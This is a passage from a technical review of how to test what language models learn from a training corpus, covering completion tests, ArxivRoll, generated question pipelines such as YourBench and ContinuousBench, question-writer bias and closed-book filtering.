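OLMo-2 also had better ranks on artificial intelligence than on the physics of social systems. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of text about AI in its training data. But the two tests use different sentences, and the sentences about AI may be easier to complete. The same problem arises whenever someone uses such a test to compare a model's knowledge of two fields.

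### Do chat models know less?

Sharma and colleagues also compared six models with their chat versions in all four fields. In most families, the chat version ranked the targets worse. The drop was largest for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B and small for Qwen2-1.5B and Llama3.1-8B, which occasionally improved.

Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a loss of performance caused by instruction training, and suggest that the developers of the worst-affected models have room to improve performance. It is at least as plausible that the test format is responsible. A chat model has learned to reply to users, who rarely send a sentence that breaks off in the middle. It may have learned who proposed federated learning and still rank "Google" lower because it ranks words that begin a reply higher. The researchers acknowledge that the format could affect their results.

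Asking both versions ordinary questions about the same facts would help separate the explanations. If the chat version answered as many correctly as the base version, its worse ranks would reflect the format, not missing knowledge. Without that check, completion ranks are better for comparing two chat models, or a model with its own continued-pretraining version, than for comparing models with and without chat training.

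### Sentences with several good endings

A cut sentence often has more than one reasonable ending. "Federated learning is a technique proposed by" could continue with "Google", but "researchers" or the first author's name would fit just as well. One prompt about the advantages of learning causal relationships ends with "robustness against", and its target is "adversarial", though "noise" would also make sense.

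If five endings are equally good and the model has no basis for choosing among them, the target's expected rank is 3 even if the model has learned everything relevant. With *m* such endings, it is (*m* + 1)/2. This matters little when comparing two versions of a model on the same test, because the same ambiguity affects both. But it makes the absolute rank hard to interpret, since nobody knows what rank a model with all the relevant knowledge would get.

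Claude's prompts have this problem too, even though they read more like definitions. One of them is "The decision-making component in reinforcement learning systems is termed an". Its target is "actor", but many specialists would say "agent", which is the target of another prompt on the same keyword.

Other prompts are too easy. One ends with "multiple restricted" and has the target "Boltzmann". "Restricted Boltzmann machine" is a fixed expression, so a model can complete it without knowing anything about the network the sentence describes. The program had also removed a citation from the middle of this sentence, leaving "proposed by" with no name after it. Such faults go into the test because the program follows fixed rules and nobody reads the results. Sharma and colleagues rely on large numbers of prompts to average out the faults, which works for random noise but not if a whole class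 of prompts measures the wrong thing.

Even a perfect completion shows only that the model associates a term with its context. A model that completes the milk fever sentence with "calcium" might still fail to recognize the disease in a collapsed cow.

### Is the text new to the model?

Sharma and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid contamination, because anyone can generate a fresh test from recent text. This works only if the model has not already been trained on that text. Their test sentences came from RedPajama, a public collection built to reproduce the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta has not published the training data for Llama2-7B, but the model was very probably trained on many of the same papers. The AI text used in the domain training came from a collection that includes scientific papers, so it may also have contained some of the test sentences.

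Overlap between the corpus and the model's training data matters more for a completion test than for a test made of questions, because each completion item is a sentence copied word for word from the corpus. If the training data included that sentence, the model trained on both the item and its answer, and it may rank the target first because it memorized the wording.

The versions of Llama2-7B trained on AI text also did better on the tests Claude wrote. The sentences in those tests did not come from the papers, so this is some evidence that the models had not merely memorized sentences.

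A researcher can avoid the overlap by using only papers published after the model's training cutoff. Such a test measures how well the model's knowledge of a field carries over to new writing, which is closer to what someone choosing between two finished models wants to know. However, it no longer shows what the model learned from a particular corpus.

### ArxivRoll

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) follow this second approach in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. Their system, ArxivRoll, generates a new test every six months from recent arXiv papers in eight fields, from biology to finance. The researchers keep each test private until they have used it, then publish it and mark it as expired. The idea comes from the one-time pad, a cipher that is secure because nobody uses the same key twice.

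ArxivRoll makes three kinds of multiple-choice items from passages of about 100 words:

- **Sequencing:** The program splits a passage into four parts and shuffles them, and the model chooses the right order from four options.
- **Cloze:** It removes several sentences from a passage, and the model chooses which sentence belongs in which gap.
- **Prediction:** It removes the last sentence, and the model picks it out from among three similar sentences taken from the same paper.

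ArxivRoll works with closed commercial models because the model only has to name an option. It also requires more than filling in a single word. To put four parts of a method description in order, a model has to follow how each step depends on the one before. But a good reader can often order them using connecting words such as "these" and "the second", without knowing the field.

Field knowledge seems to have only a small effect on the scores. On the first sequencing test, Llama 3.3 70B's scores across eight fields ranged from 34.9 percent in mathematics to 39 percent in finance. The differences would probably be larger if the test depended heavily on specialist knowledge. Liang and colleagues see the small differences as a sign that the test is fair across fields.

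To check that the method is stable, they generated the computer science test 32 times from the same papers. Llama3-8B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 point across these tests. But the model scores close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and random guessing on 3,000 four-option items would produce a similar standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The experiment therefore can't show that regenerated tests measure the same ability.

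A better sign is the rank correlation with results from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It was 0.76 for sequencing, 0.73 for prediction and 0.61 for cloze.

### How far do public scores overstate ability?

Liang and colleagues also use ArxivRoll to estimate how much public benchmarks flatter a model. Their "rugged score" compares a model's accuracy on a public test, *P*, with its accuracy on a private test in the same field, *C*:

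$$\text{rugged score} = \frac{2(P-C)}{P+C}$$

The measure is the gap between the two accuracies divided by their average. The full version averages this value over the fields and adds a similar term for tests that have no counterpart. A model with 70 percent accuracy on the public test and 35 percent on the private one gets 0.67.

The public tests are mainly MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which consist of exam questions, while the private tests require models to arrange sentences. Arranging sentences is harder, so a model that had never seen an MMLU question could easily score 70 percent on the public tests and 35 percent on the private ones. A positive rugged score is therefore not evidence of a leak. Comparing two models' scores is somewhat more informative, because the difference in difficulty is the same for both, but only if both answer in the required form.

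Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has the highest rugged score in the paper, 1.41, and averaged about 5 percent on the private prediction items. That is far below what guessing would score, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged about 37 percent. The larger model can hardly be that much worse at recognizing the next sentence. It probably lost most of its points because of the form of its answers, since Liang and colleagues allowed at most 50 tokens and required an exact match.

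The effect on the rugged score is large. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged about 13 percent over all three kinds of items. A model that gets 80 percent on the public test and 13 percent on the private one has a rugged score of 1.44. If it instead guessed blindly on the private test in the right format and got 25 percent, its score would be 1.05, so much of the apparent overestimation would disappear even though the model knew nothing more.

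Later rounds have the same problem. In the 2025 round, Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 44.3 percent, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.2 percent. The main score for the 2026 round leaves out empty responses, and the researchers report separately how many items each model answered. Kimi K2.6 leads that round with 70.8 percent but answered fewer than 90 of the 1,121 items.

The models that answered nearly everything reveal another problem. The table shows their average accuracy across the eight fields in the 2026 round, with an older small model for comparison.

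| Model | Sequencing | Cloze | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 59% | 28% | 74% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 61% | 28% | 68% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 56% | 29% | 73% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 28% | 22% | 38% |

The three leading models do far better than the small one on sequencing and prediction, but barely beat guessing on the cloze items. A model that usually recognizes the next sentence should probably do better than that at putting missing sentences back into their gaps, so faulty items or wrong answer keys seem more likely than a real weakness. A quick check would be to read a few dozen cloze items where all three models chose the same answer and were marked wrong.

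The private tests also don't stay new for long. The first round used papers from April to September 2024, and the AAAI paper reports results on it for models released in 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. Their developers could have trained them on the 2024 papers. Even if the training data didn't include the shuffled items, it may have included the original passages, with the sentences in the right order.

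Liang and colleagues plan to add expired ArxivRoll tests to the public side of the comparison. This would improve the comparison because the public and private tests would then have the same format, and differences in difficulty would mostly cancel out. The published rounds already allow a rough version of this comparison. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 40.5 percent on the 2025 round and 37.6 percent on the 2026 round, a drop small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored higher on the 2026 round, 33.9 percent against 28.4 percent. Neither result suggests that the older papers gave these models much of an advantage.

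## How are questions and answers generated from a corpus and checked?

A program can extract completion items directly from a corpus, but ordinary questions have to be written. Researchers usually have a language model write them, because writing a question with the source text at hand is much easier than answering it from memory. The model makes mistakes, so most of the work is checking the questions and answers it produces.

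### The procedure

Suppose the veterinary company's training corpus also includes reports from farms, and one report contains this invented paragraph:

> In March 2026, copper poisoning killed 14 of the 220 ewes on a farm near Hallow Fell. Sheep tolerate less copper than cattle, and the ewes had been eating cattle pellets that contained 38 milligrams of copper per kilogram.

Eight steps turn the corpus into a test.

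1. **Sample documents by topic.** The researcher groups the documents by topic and draws some from each group, so that the topics with the most text don't crowd out the rest. If copper poisoning makes up 1 percent of the documents, a random sample of 50 would miss it about 60 percent of the time.

2. **Extract the facts.** A language model lists the separate facts before it writes any questions. Here it lists the number of deaths, the lower tolerance of sheep and the copper content of the pellets. This prevents superficial and repetitive questions. When the researchers behind *Savaal* (2025) gave GPT-4o a whole research paper and asked for 20 questions, many of the questions missed the key ideas. Large batches often contained duplicates, even though the instructions forbade them.

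3. **Write questions that stand alone.** "How many ewes died?" makes sense only next to the paragraph, so the question has to name the place and date. Otherwise a model could fail because it can't tell what the question is about. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had a model rewrite human questions in this way. "What day was the game played on?" became a question about the date of Super Bowl 50.

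4. **Remove questions the base model can answer closed-book.** The base model already knows that sheep tolerate less copper than cattle, so that question goes. This step keeps the researcher from crediting the training with earlier knowledge. It also removes questions that need no source at all. One of Majurski and Matuszek's asks what the 50th Super Bowl would have been called in Roman numerals.

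5. **Confirm that the source contains the answer.** A second model tries to answer each question with the paragraph in its prompt. Suppose the question writer also asked how many ewes recovered, with the answer 206. It had subtracted 14 from 220, but the paragraph doesn't say that the other ewes were ever ill. The second model can't find the answer, so the question goes. This step catches wrong answer keys and questions that the corpus can't answer.

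6. **Count the supporting documents.** The researcher repeats the open-book check with other documents that might contain the answer. Six reports give the number of deaths, but only this one gives the copper content. Without these counts, a researcher might blame the training method when a model misses a fact that the corpus stated only once.

7. **Remove duplicates.** Another farm report led to the question "How many sheep did copper kill near Hallow Fell in March 2026?" It has the same answer as the question about ewes, so the researcher keeps only one of them. Otherwise one fact would count twice.

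8. **Keep the questions out of training.** The paragraph stays in the corpus, but the two remaining questions, their answers and any paraphrases of them stay out. The researcher also needs a separate set of questions for choosing between versions of the model. Picking the best of 20 versions on the final test would favor a lucky one.

### YourBench

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source program that automates much of this for any set of documents. The program splits each document into passages and gives the model writing the questions one passage at a time, with a summary of the whole document for context. It uses several models because each tends to pick out different things.

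The writer must also quote the words that support its answer. The program compares each quotation *q*ᵢ with the passage *c* and calculates a partial ratio, which measures how closely the quotation matches the most similar stretch of the passage. It then averages the ratios over the *N* quotations for that question:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{PartialRatio}(q_i, c)$$

A question stays only if its quotation scores above 0.85, where 1 is an exact match. This removes invented quotations but allows small errors. It doesn't check whether the quotation supports the answer. The question about recovered ewes would pass with an exact quotation of "14 of the 220 ewes", so the open-book check is still necessary.

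Shashidhar and colleagues had trained annotators rate 2,000 of the questions, using 20 annotators in all and three ratings per question. A question counted as valid if the majority found it clear, sensible, answerable from the source and supported by its quotation. About 85 percent were valid, and the highest rate was 96 percent, for questions by OpenAI's o3-mini.

About one question in seven was therefore faulty even after the automatic checks. If no model can answer the faulty questions correctly, a 30-point gain on the valid ones becomes a 25.5-point gain on the whole test. That difference is tolerable when the gain is large, but someone should read the questions when the gain is small.

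Generated questions need to be varied as well as valid, so the most reliable model isn't necessarily the best question writer. o3-mini's questions were valid most often, but they had little variety and often covered routine matters. Qwen2.5 32B's questions were the most varied but slightly less often valid. DeepSeek V3 did well on both measures.

YourBench removes duplicates by grouping questions whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9. It keeps one question from each group and weights it by the size of the group, so a question kept from a group of five counts five times. Shashidhar and colleagues want the weights to reflect how prominent a concept is in the text, but the weights also reflect what the question writers tend to ask about. Counting each fact once is a better way to measure what share of a corpus's facts a model has learned.

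To test the whole system, Shashidhar and colleagues generated new versions of seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each, for less than $2 per subject. The new questions were harder. Average scores on the old and new tests had a rank correlation of 1, but the correlation across the 56 combinations of subject and model was only about 0.30. Some of this disagreement may arise because the increase in difficulty varied by subject. For example, the new astronomy test could be much harder than the old one, and the new anatomy test only slightly harder. The perfect correlation also rests on just seven averages, which is odd because the comparison covered eight models. The result is encouraging for ranking models overall, but a score in a single subject could depend heavily on which questions the program generated.

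### Broad coverage or a compact test?

A test that covers more of the corpus costs more to check and run, and many of the extra questions may add little. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, try to balance the two with a method called Comp-Comp, short for comprehensiveness and compactness. It computes embeddings for the corpus passages and the questions, then estimates how densely each set fills the area around any point *d*. The two densities are *f*<sub>C</sub> for the corpus and *f*<sub>Q</sub> for the questions:

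$$\Delta(d) = \log\frac{f_C(d)}{f_Q(d)}$$

If the passages around sheep poisoning are twice as dense as the questions, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. A value above a chosen threshold marks a gap, and the program writes more questions there. To keep the corpus compact, it adds a new batch of text only if the batch's density pattern has a correlation below 0.05 with that of the existing text.

Chen and colleagues used the method to build PolyBench, which has 24,883 questions about a university's staff, courses and departments. That is 1.7 percent of the question-answer pairs they could have generated. They also report removing 68 percent of the redundant entries in an unfiltered web crawl.

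Density is a useful guide to neglected topics but a poor measure of corpus coverage, because different facts can have nearly the same embedding. A question about the number of dead ewes may make the whole Hallow Fell paragraph look covered, although no question covers the copper in the pellets. The method also aims for questions in proportion to the amount of text, which may not match what users need. In PolyBench, 56 percent of the questions are about staff, such as whether someone is a full professor, and templates can easily produce such questions from staff records.

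Chen and colleagues added questions from online forums and FAQs to cover what users want to know. This makes sense for a test of usefulness, but in a test of what a model learned from a corpus, these questions must also pass the open-book check, because people often ask about things the corpus doesn't mention.

The number of questions needed depends on how finely the researcher wants to divide the results. With 500 questions, the standard error of the total score is at most about 2.2 points. If those questions cover 50 topics equally, each topic has ten questions, and the standard error of its score can be as high as about 16 points. A test of this size can therefore show that a model learned from the corpus, but a much larger one is needed to show which topics it learned.

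### ContinuousBench

The most complete example of a corpus with a matching test is *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, June 2026), which examines whether artificial text can replace sensitive documents, such as clinical notes, as training data. This required questions that a model could answer only if knowledge from the original documents had reached it.

Liu and colleagues require what they call access dependency, meaning that the base model must do badly on the questions without the corpus and that training on the corpus must raise its score substantially. If the score stays low after training on the documents, the questions may require something that can't be learned from them. Liu and colleagues plan to release a new corpus and matching questions every quarter, because future models may train on the current ones.

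The benchmark has a fictional track and a news track. The fictional track, Geminon, describes 600 invented creatures modeled on Pokémon. A program draws their heights, weights and fighting statistics at random, and a language model generates their names. Gemini 2.5 Pro then writes encyclopedia entries, field notes, comparisons and accounts of how the creatures evolve. In the version used for the experiments, 480 of the creatures have about 200 articles supporting each fact, and the other 120 have one article each. The questions follow templates, such as "What is the ability of Boreling?"

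The news track starts from about 1.77 million English-language articles from September 2025. Liu and colleagues grouped articles about the same events, took the 500 largest groups, and set aside 69 that were mostly spam. From the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 5,947 facts, each stated in at least three articles, and then used the facts and articles to write 4,468 questions. The researchers inspected samples and found these questions much better than those written in a single step.

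Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 39.7 percent of the questions correctly without seeing any articles, though it was unlikely to have known the news. Some answers were easy to guess, such as "Netflix" for the company that had hosted a party for the 2025 Emmy Awards. Liu and colleagues removed these questions and the 3 percent that were ambiguous, which left 2,604.

To count how many articles supported each answer, they retrieved up to 1,000 likely articles per question and gave them one at a time to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An article counted if the model answered correctly with that article in its prompt. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had named the wrong referee for a cricket match between India and Pakistan. The smaller model gave the right name, Andy Pycroft, with 648 of the retrieved articles.

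This method tests whether an article helps a model answer, unlike the search that Gu and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues call their counts conservative because they omit supporting articles outside the top 1,000. But the counts can be too high if an irrelevant article prompts a lucky guess. A different model took the closed-book test, so a correct answer doesn't strictly prove that the article made the difference. A fairer check would give Flash-Lite the same question with and without the article.

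Liu and colleagues then continued the pretraining of two small Gemma 3 models on about 200,000 articles from each track.

| Model | Geminon before | Geminon after | News before | News after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 billion parameters** | 1.0% | 88.2% | 9.6% | 51.3% |
| **4 billion parameters** | 1.1% | 96.4% | 14.1% | 70.4% |

The Geminon scores are for facts with about 200 supporting articles, and the news scores are for questions with at least 200. These gains are far larger than any that domain-trained models have shown on public exams. But the conditions were favorable, because every article in the news training set supported at least one question, while most of the text in an ordinary corpus would be unrelated to the questions.

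### How support count affects accuracy

On all 1,415 news questions in the final test, the larger model scored 53.9 percent after training, compared with 91 percent on questions with at least 600 supporting articles. Liu and colleagues report results for overlapping groups. Subtracting each group from the next gives these separate ranges:

| Supporting articles | Questions | Before training | After training |
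|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than 200** | 855 | 4.6% | 43.0% |
| **200–399** | 294 | 13.6% | 58.5% |
| **400–599** | 133 | 12.8% | 75.9% |
| **600–799** | 79 | 16.5% | 92.4% |
| **800 or more** | 54 | 16.7% | 88.9% |

Accuracy rises steadily up to about 600 articles. With 54 questions, the slight drop at the end could easily be due to chance. Widely reported events are also easier to guess, as the scores before training show, but this explains only a small part of the increase.

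The fictional track gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same question templates for rare and common facts. After training, the larger model correctly answered 96.4 percent of questions about facts that each appeared in roughly 200 articles, but 5 percent of questions about facts that appeared in a single article. Training went through the corpus about 1.6 times, so a rare fact typically appeared once or twice during training and a common one about 320 times.

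If the test had covered only facts that appear once in the corpus, the model would have seemed to have learned almost nothing from it. In the veterinary example, the company should expect its model to do better on the number of dead ewes than on the copper content of the pellets, and should report scores for the two kinds of question separately.

### Why private synthetic text seemed good enough

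A hospital might want others to benefit from its clinical notes without releasing them. It can train a model on the notes under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result, and then have the model write artificial notes. A number called ε sets the limit, and lower values give stronger privacy.

Researchers had mostly judged such text by how closely it resembled the original and whether models trained on it could do simple classification. Liu and colleagues ran these tests alongside their own. In the table, the Yelp and IMDB tests involve classifying reviews as positive or negative, and the OpenReview test involves predicting the score a reviewer gave a research paper. All results are for the model with 4 billion parameters, and the private text has an ε of 10.

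| Test | No training | Private synthetic text | Ordinary synthetic text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yelp** | 95.5% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| **IMDB** | 94.2% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| **OpenReview** | 51.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 61.9% |
| **Geminon** | 1.1% | 3.9% | 92.5% | 96.4% |

Private synthetic text looks almost as good as the original on the review tests because the base model could already recognize a positive review. The text only had to preserve the general style and the kinds of words that go with each label. On Geminon, it had to preserve particular names and numbers, and nearly all of them were gone. (The paper's detailed results put the private score even lower, at 2.9 percent.)

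MAUVE, a measure of stylistic similarity, also did not reveal the loss. The private Geminon text scored 0.73 and the ordinary synthetic text 0.83, while two samples of the original corpus scored 0.87 against each other. The private text still read like articles about Geminon, but it had the wrong facts.

Private text also did badly on news, though the paper reports two different scores, 5.8 percent in the main text and 19.6 percent in the detailed results. The second is slightly above the untrained model's score. Both are far below the 65.5 percent that ordinary synthetic text achieved.

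Liu and colleagues suspect that private training itself causes the loss of rare facts. It limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise. Unusual names and numbers normally cause large changes, so the limit may affect them most. This explanation is untested. But a model trained privately on the original Geminon articles scored only 2.5 percent, so the loss begins before the model writes any artificial text.

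They also tried a method without private training, in which the base model writes candidate texts and a private procedure selects those most like the originals. The smaller model scored 0.2 percent on Geminon after training on the selected texts. Selection can't add facts that are missing from the candidates. The generated texts also contained errors, such as a news article that incorrectly gave Taylor Swift's birthplace as Swansea, Wales.

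### Errors and preferences of the question writer

A model may have an advantage on a test it wrote. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate mathematics and language-understanding tests. They then compared each model's accuracy, relative to the average model's, on its own test and on a human-made one. The advantage on a model's own test averaged 10.3 percent of the average model's accuracy in mathematics and 5.8 percent in language understanding. If the average model scores 60 percent, the mathematics advantage is about 6 points.

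Wrong answer keys accounted for 67 to 80 percent of the advantage, depending on the subject. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, so its wrong answer is marked correct. The choice of questions and the writing style mattered much less. These models wrote questions from a description of the task, without source documents. Taking the answers from a document and checking them against it should remove much of the problem, at least when the model writing the questions is good enough. Majurski and Matuszek found noticeably more errors in questions by smaller models, even when those models had the source.

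Yuan and colleagues nearly eliminated the advantage by having several models write questions, reword one another's questions and help correct one another's answers. The average correlation with human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

A model that writes the questions shouldn't also judge the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) had three leading models write texts, translate them and judge the translations. Each model ranked its own translations first. Claude Opus 4 ranked 0.09 places higher than it did under the other models when it only wrote the texts, and 0.55 places higher when it also judged the translations. The models wrote poorly in most of the languages tested, such as Bemba and Aymara, so the effect is probably smaller for a test in English. Short factual answers also leave a judge less room for favoritism.

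These preferences matter most when comparing models from different developers. In *ContinuousBench*, Google models wrote, filtered and graded the news questions, and the tested models were also Google's. But the paper mainly compared each model before and after training, so any shared preference should largely cancel out.

### Trivial questions

A question can be correct and still not be worth asking. *DR Pixel* (2026), a test of how well AI systems answer questions from research papers, showed a model only a paper's abstract and asked it whether a curious reader might plausibly ask each question. This check rejected 69 percent of the questions that reached it, far more than any earlier check on wording or form. Most of the rejected questions were presumably written backward from some detail in the text.

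The check is a good remedy if the test is meant to reflect what people want to know. It is less suitable for measuring what a model learned, because recalling a dull fact can show learning as well as recalling an interesting one. It could also remove facts that matter in practice. Someone who has read only a summary of the Hallow Fell report might not think to ask about the copper content of the pellets, but a farmer choosing feed would need to know it.

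### Filtering against one model

Closed-book filtering can make comparisons between models unfair. Suppose models A and B each know 40 of 100 facts, with 30 in common. If a researcher removes the 40 questions that A can answer, A knows none of the remaining 60 answers and B knows 10. B now appears better, although both models know the same number of facts. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a related problem in older tests, where filtering could especially disadvantage models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

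It is better to use several models. In the example with A and B, removing every question that either model can answer leaves 50 that neither can. For *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long documents, three models from two developers attempted all 1,604 questions without the documents. The researchers removed the 190 questions that at least two of the models answered correctly. Requiring two correct answers protects against removing a good question because of one lucky guess.

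A filter can still miss questions that another model can guess. The larger Gemma model got 14.1 percent of the well-supported news questions right before training, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed all of them and Gemma 3 came out before the events took place. Filters also become outdated. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test on historical financial documents, removed questions that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1 could answer from memory, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of the rest from memory. Users of such a test should therefore measure each new base model's closed-book score instead of assuming it is near zero.

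Filtering also changes what the test represents. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) notes that after suspected leaks are removed, the remaining questions may not be typical of the original test. In the news track, the filter removed questions whose answers were easy to guess and kept those with more surprising answers. The filtered test can show that a model learned new facts, but not what share of all the facts in the corpus it now knows. To estimate that share, a researcher should keep the removed questions as a separate set, which can also show whether training made the model forget something it knew.

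### Comparing models trained on different corpora

Scores on a test built from a cattle handbook aren't comparable with scores on one built from a horse handbook, because one test may have harder questions or cover facts that its corpus repeats more often. Even tests built to resemble existing ones can differ from them in difficulty. YourBench's versions of MMLU were harder than the originals, while models did slightly better on Majurski and Matuszek's generated questions than on the human-written ones.

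The companies can learn more by giving both tests to both models and to their shared base model. Suppose these are the results:

| | Cattle test | Horse test |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 40% | 35% |
| **Model trained on the cattle handbook** | 75% | 36% |
| **Model trained on the horse handbook** | 41% | 60% |

Each model improved mainly on its own subject, so the gains came from the handbooks, not from general practice with questions. The cattle model gained 35 of the 60 percentage points its base model had missed, or 58 percent. The horse model gained 25 of 65, or 38 percent.

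This still doesn't show that the cattle company has the better training method, because its handbook may repeat its facts more often. Comparing questions with similar support counts would be fairer, but to find out which method is better, we would have to use both on the same handbook.

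## Does a high score on a corpus-built test show knowledge or recall?

A high score on a corpus-built test shows that a model learned something from the corpus, if its base model scored low. Whether it shows knowledge or only recall depends on how far the questions depart from the training text. On a test made entirely of completions, a model that can only finish familiar sentences could score as high as one that can diagnose a sick cow.

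### A ladder of evidence

Suppose the veterinary handbook contains the sentence "Milk fever in dairy cows follows a fall in blood calcium". The table lists five ways to test a model on this fact, roughly from weakest to strongest evidence.

| Task | Example | Answer | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completion** | Milk fever in dairy cows follows a fall in blood … | Calcium | The model may only have memorized the sentence |
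| **Paraphrase** | Which mineral runs low in a cow with milk fever? | Calcium | The fact doesn't depend on the original wording |
| **Reversal** | Which disease follows when a dairy cow's blood calcium falls? | Milk fever | The model can start from either end of the fact |
| **Combination** | Which drug in the pharmacy chapter would correct the cause of milk fever? | Calcium borogluconate | The model can connect two passages |
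| **Application** | A dairy cow collapses two days after calving and cannot stand. Which mineral is most likely low in her blood? | Calcium | The model can recognize a case that nobody has named |

A question belongs where the table puts it only if the training text doesn't already make the connection being tested. If the pharmacy chapter lists milk fever among the uses of calcium borogluconate, the combination question only paraphrases that line.

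*Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Berglund and others on the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The handbook's sentence trains a model to predict "calcium" after "milk fever", but not "milk fever" after "calcium". A reversal question should therefore ask for a written answer, because if it lists four diseases, the model can recall the cause of each, which is the direction it was trained in.

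The order of the tasks is only approximate. The handbook probably names milk fever first and then describes its signs, while the application question starts from the signs. A model could fail that question because it reverses the handbook's order, even if the model would reason well about a cow once it had recalled milk fever.

### Questioning a model about its reading

Most experiments that train a model on a small corpus and then question it rely on paraphrase questions. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early example. Its corpus was 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, from the reading-comprehension benchmark QuALITY. The researchers used the benchmark's 4,609 four-option questions, adding the text's title and author to each question so that it made sense without the text.

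Llama 3 8B answered these questions less accurately after continued pretraining on the articles themselves. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo write a much larger corpus, using a method called EntiGraph. GPT-4 Turbo lists the people, places and concepts in an article, then discusses how pairs and triples of them are related in the article. It might write one text from the handbook about milk fever and calving, and another about calving, calcium and muscle weakness. The generated corpus had 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the original.

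Training on it raised closed-book accuracy from 39.49 to 56.22 percent. The base model scored 60.35 percent when it could search the articles, so training provided about 80 percent of the gain that search did. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because Llama 3 8B made poor use of the articles. The search found the right article for 99.63 percent of the questions, and GPT-4 scored 86.09 percent when given the article. After correction for blind guessing, the trained model's closed-book accuracy was roughly 42 percent, up from 19 percent before training.

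In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) got larger gains by having the model generate its own study strategies for each document, such as putting events on a timeline, and then apply each strategy to produce new training text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 4 billion words of text from each of several methods. They tested it on FinanceBench, which covers companies' financial filings, and on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, using only the 3,449 questions that have a Wikipedia article as a source.

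| Training text | SimpleQA, Wikipedia part | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None (base model)** | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| **Source documents, repeated** | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| **Paraphrases** | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| **Questions and answers** | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| **Active Reading, general** | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| **Active Reading, aimed at the test** | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
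| **None, but sources supplied with the question** | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

On SimpleQA, the model trained with Active Reading did as well as the base model given the source. On the FinanceBench questions that only require finding information, it reached 78 percent of the open-book score, but on the whole test, which also requires calculation and reasoning, it reached only 60 percent. The trained model seems to fall further below the open-book score when it has to use a fact than when it only has to state it.

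The 66 percent on SimpleQA also depends on the choice of training documents, which were the articles that contain the answers, about 0.1 percent of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other articles, the score fell substantially. They recovered it with a higher learning rate and more general text, while keeping the amount of training on the original articles fixed. A model trained on all of Wikipedia without extra weight for those articles scored 23.5 percent on the full SimpleQA, compared with 7.3 percent for its base model.

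A follow-up, *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), combines generated questions and answers with Active Reading documents. It compares four mixtures of the two, and an equal split worked best. The questions may help a model store facts, but they also give it practice for a test made up of questions.

### Why varied restatements help

Zhu and colleagues explain the benefit of restatements by treating every position in a text as a training example, in which the preceding words are the input and the next token is the correct label. Repeating a sentence repeats the same example, while rewording it gives the model a new input with the same label. A test question is another input with that label, so the more varied the training inputs, the more likely the model is to answer it correctly.

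In a new study, researchers tested this on 1,000 invented people, each with a birth date, college, major, hometown and employer. They based the design on the controlled biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, who had found that adding paraphrases to the training text helps a model answer questions later. In one example from the new study, the employer always comes right after the major. A model trained only on this version can learn to predict the employer from the exact words before it, without firmly connecting it to the person's name.

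Qwen 2 1.5B, a small open model, gave exact answers to 7.1 percent of the questions after training on one version of each biography, and to 24.9 percent after training on three paraphrased versions. Both runs used the same number of training steps, so the gain didn't come from extra training.

Changes in formatting helped almost as much as paraphrases. When Zhu and colleagues put the single version in quotation marks, indented it or added extra spaces, accuracy rose to 24.3 percent. These changes don't explain the facts in a new way, but seem to help by making it harder for the model to rely on one exact string. Adding a training method that favors solutions less sensitive to small parameter changes raised accuracy to 43.2 percent, and also adding the paraphrases raised it to 74.9 percent.

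Much of the advantage of paraphrases disappeared once the models had practiced answering questions. After training on questions and answers about half of the people, Qwen's accuracy on the other half rose to 52.8 percent with one version of each biography and 54.5 percent with three. The gap shrank from almost 18 points to less than 2. The practice material contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must already have stored many of those facts from a single wording but been unable to produce them when asked.

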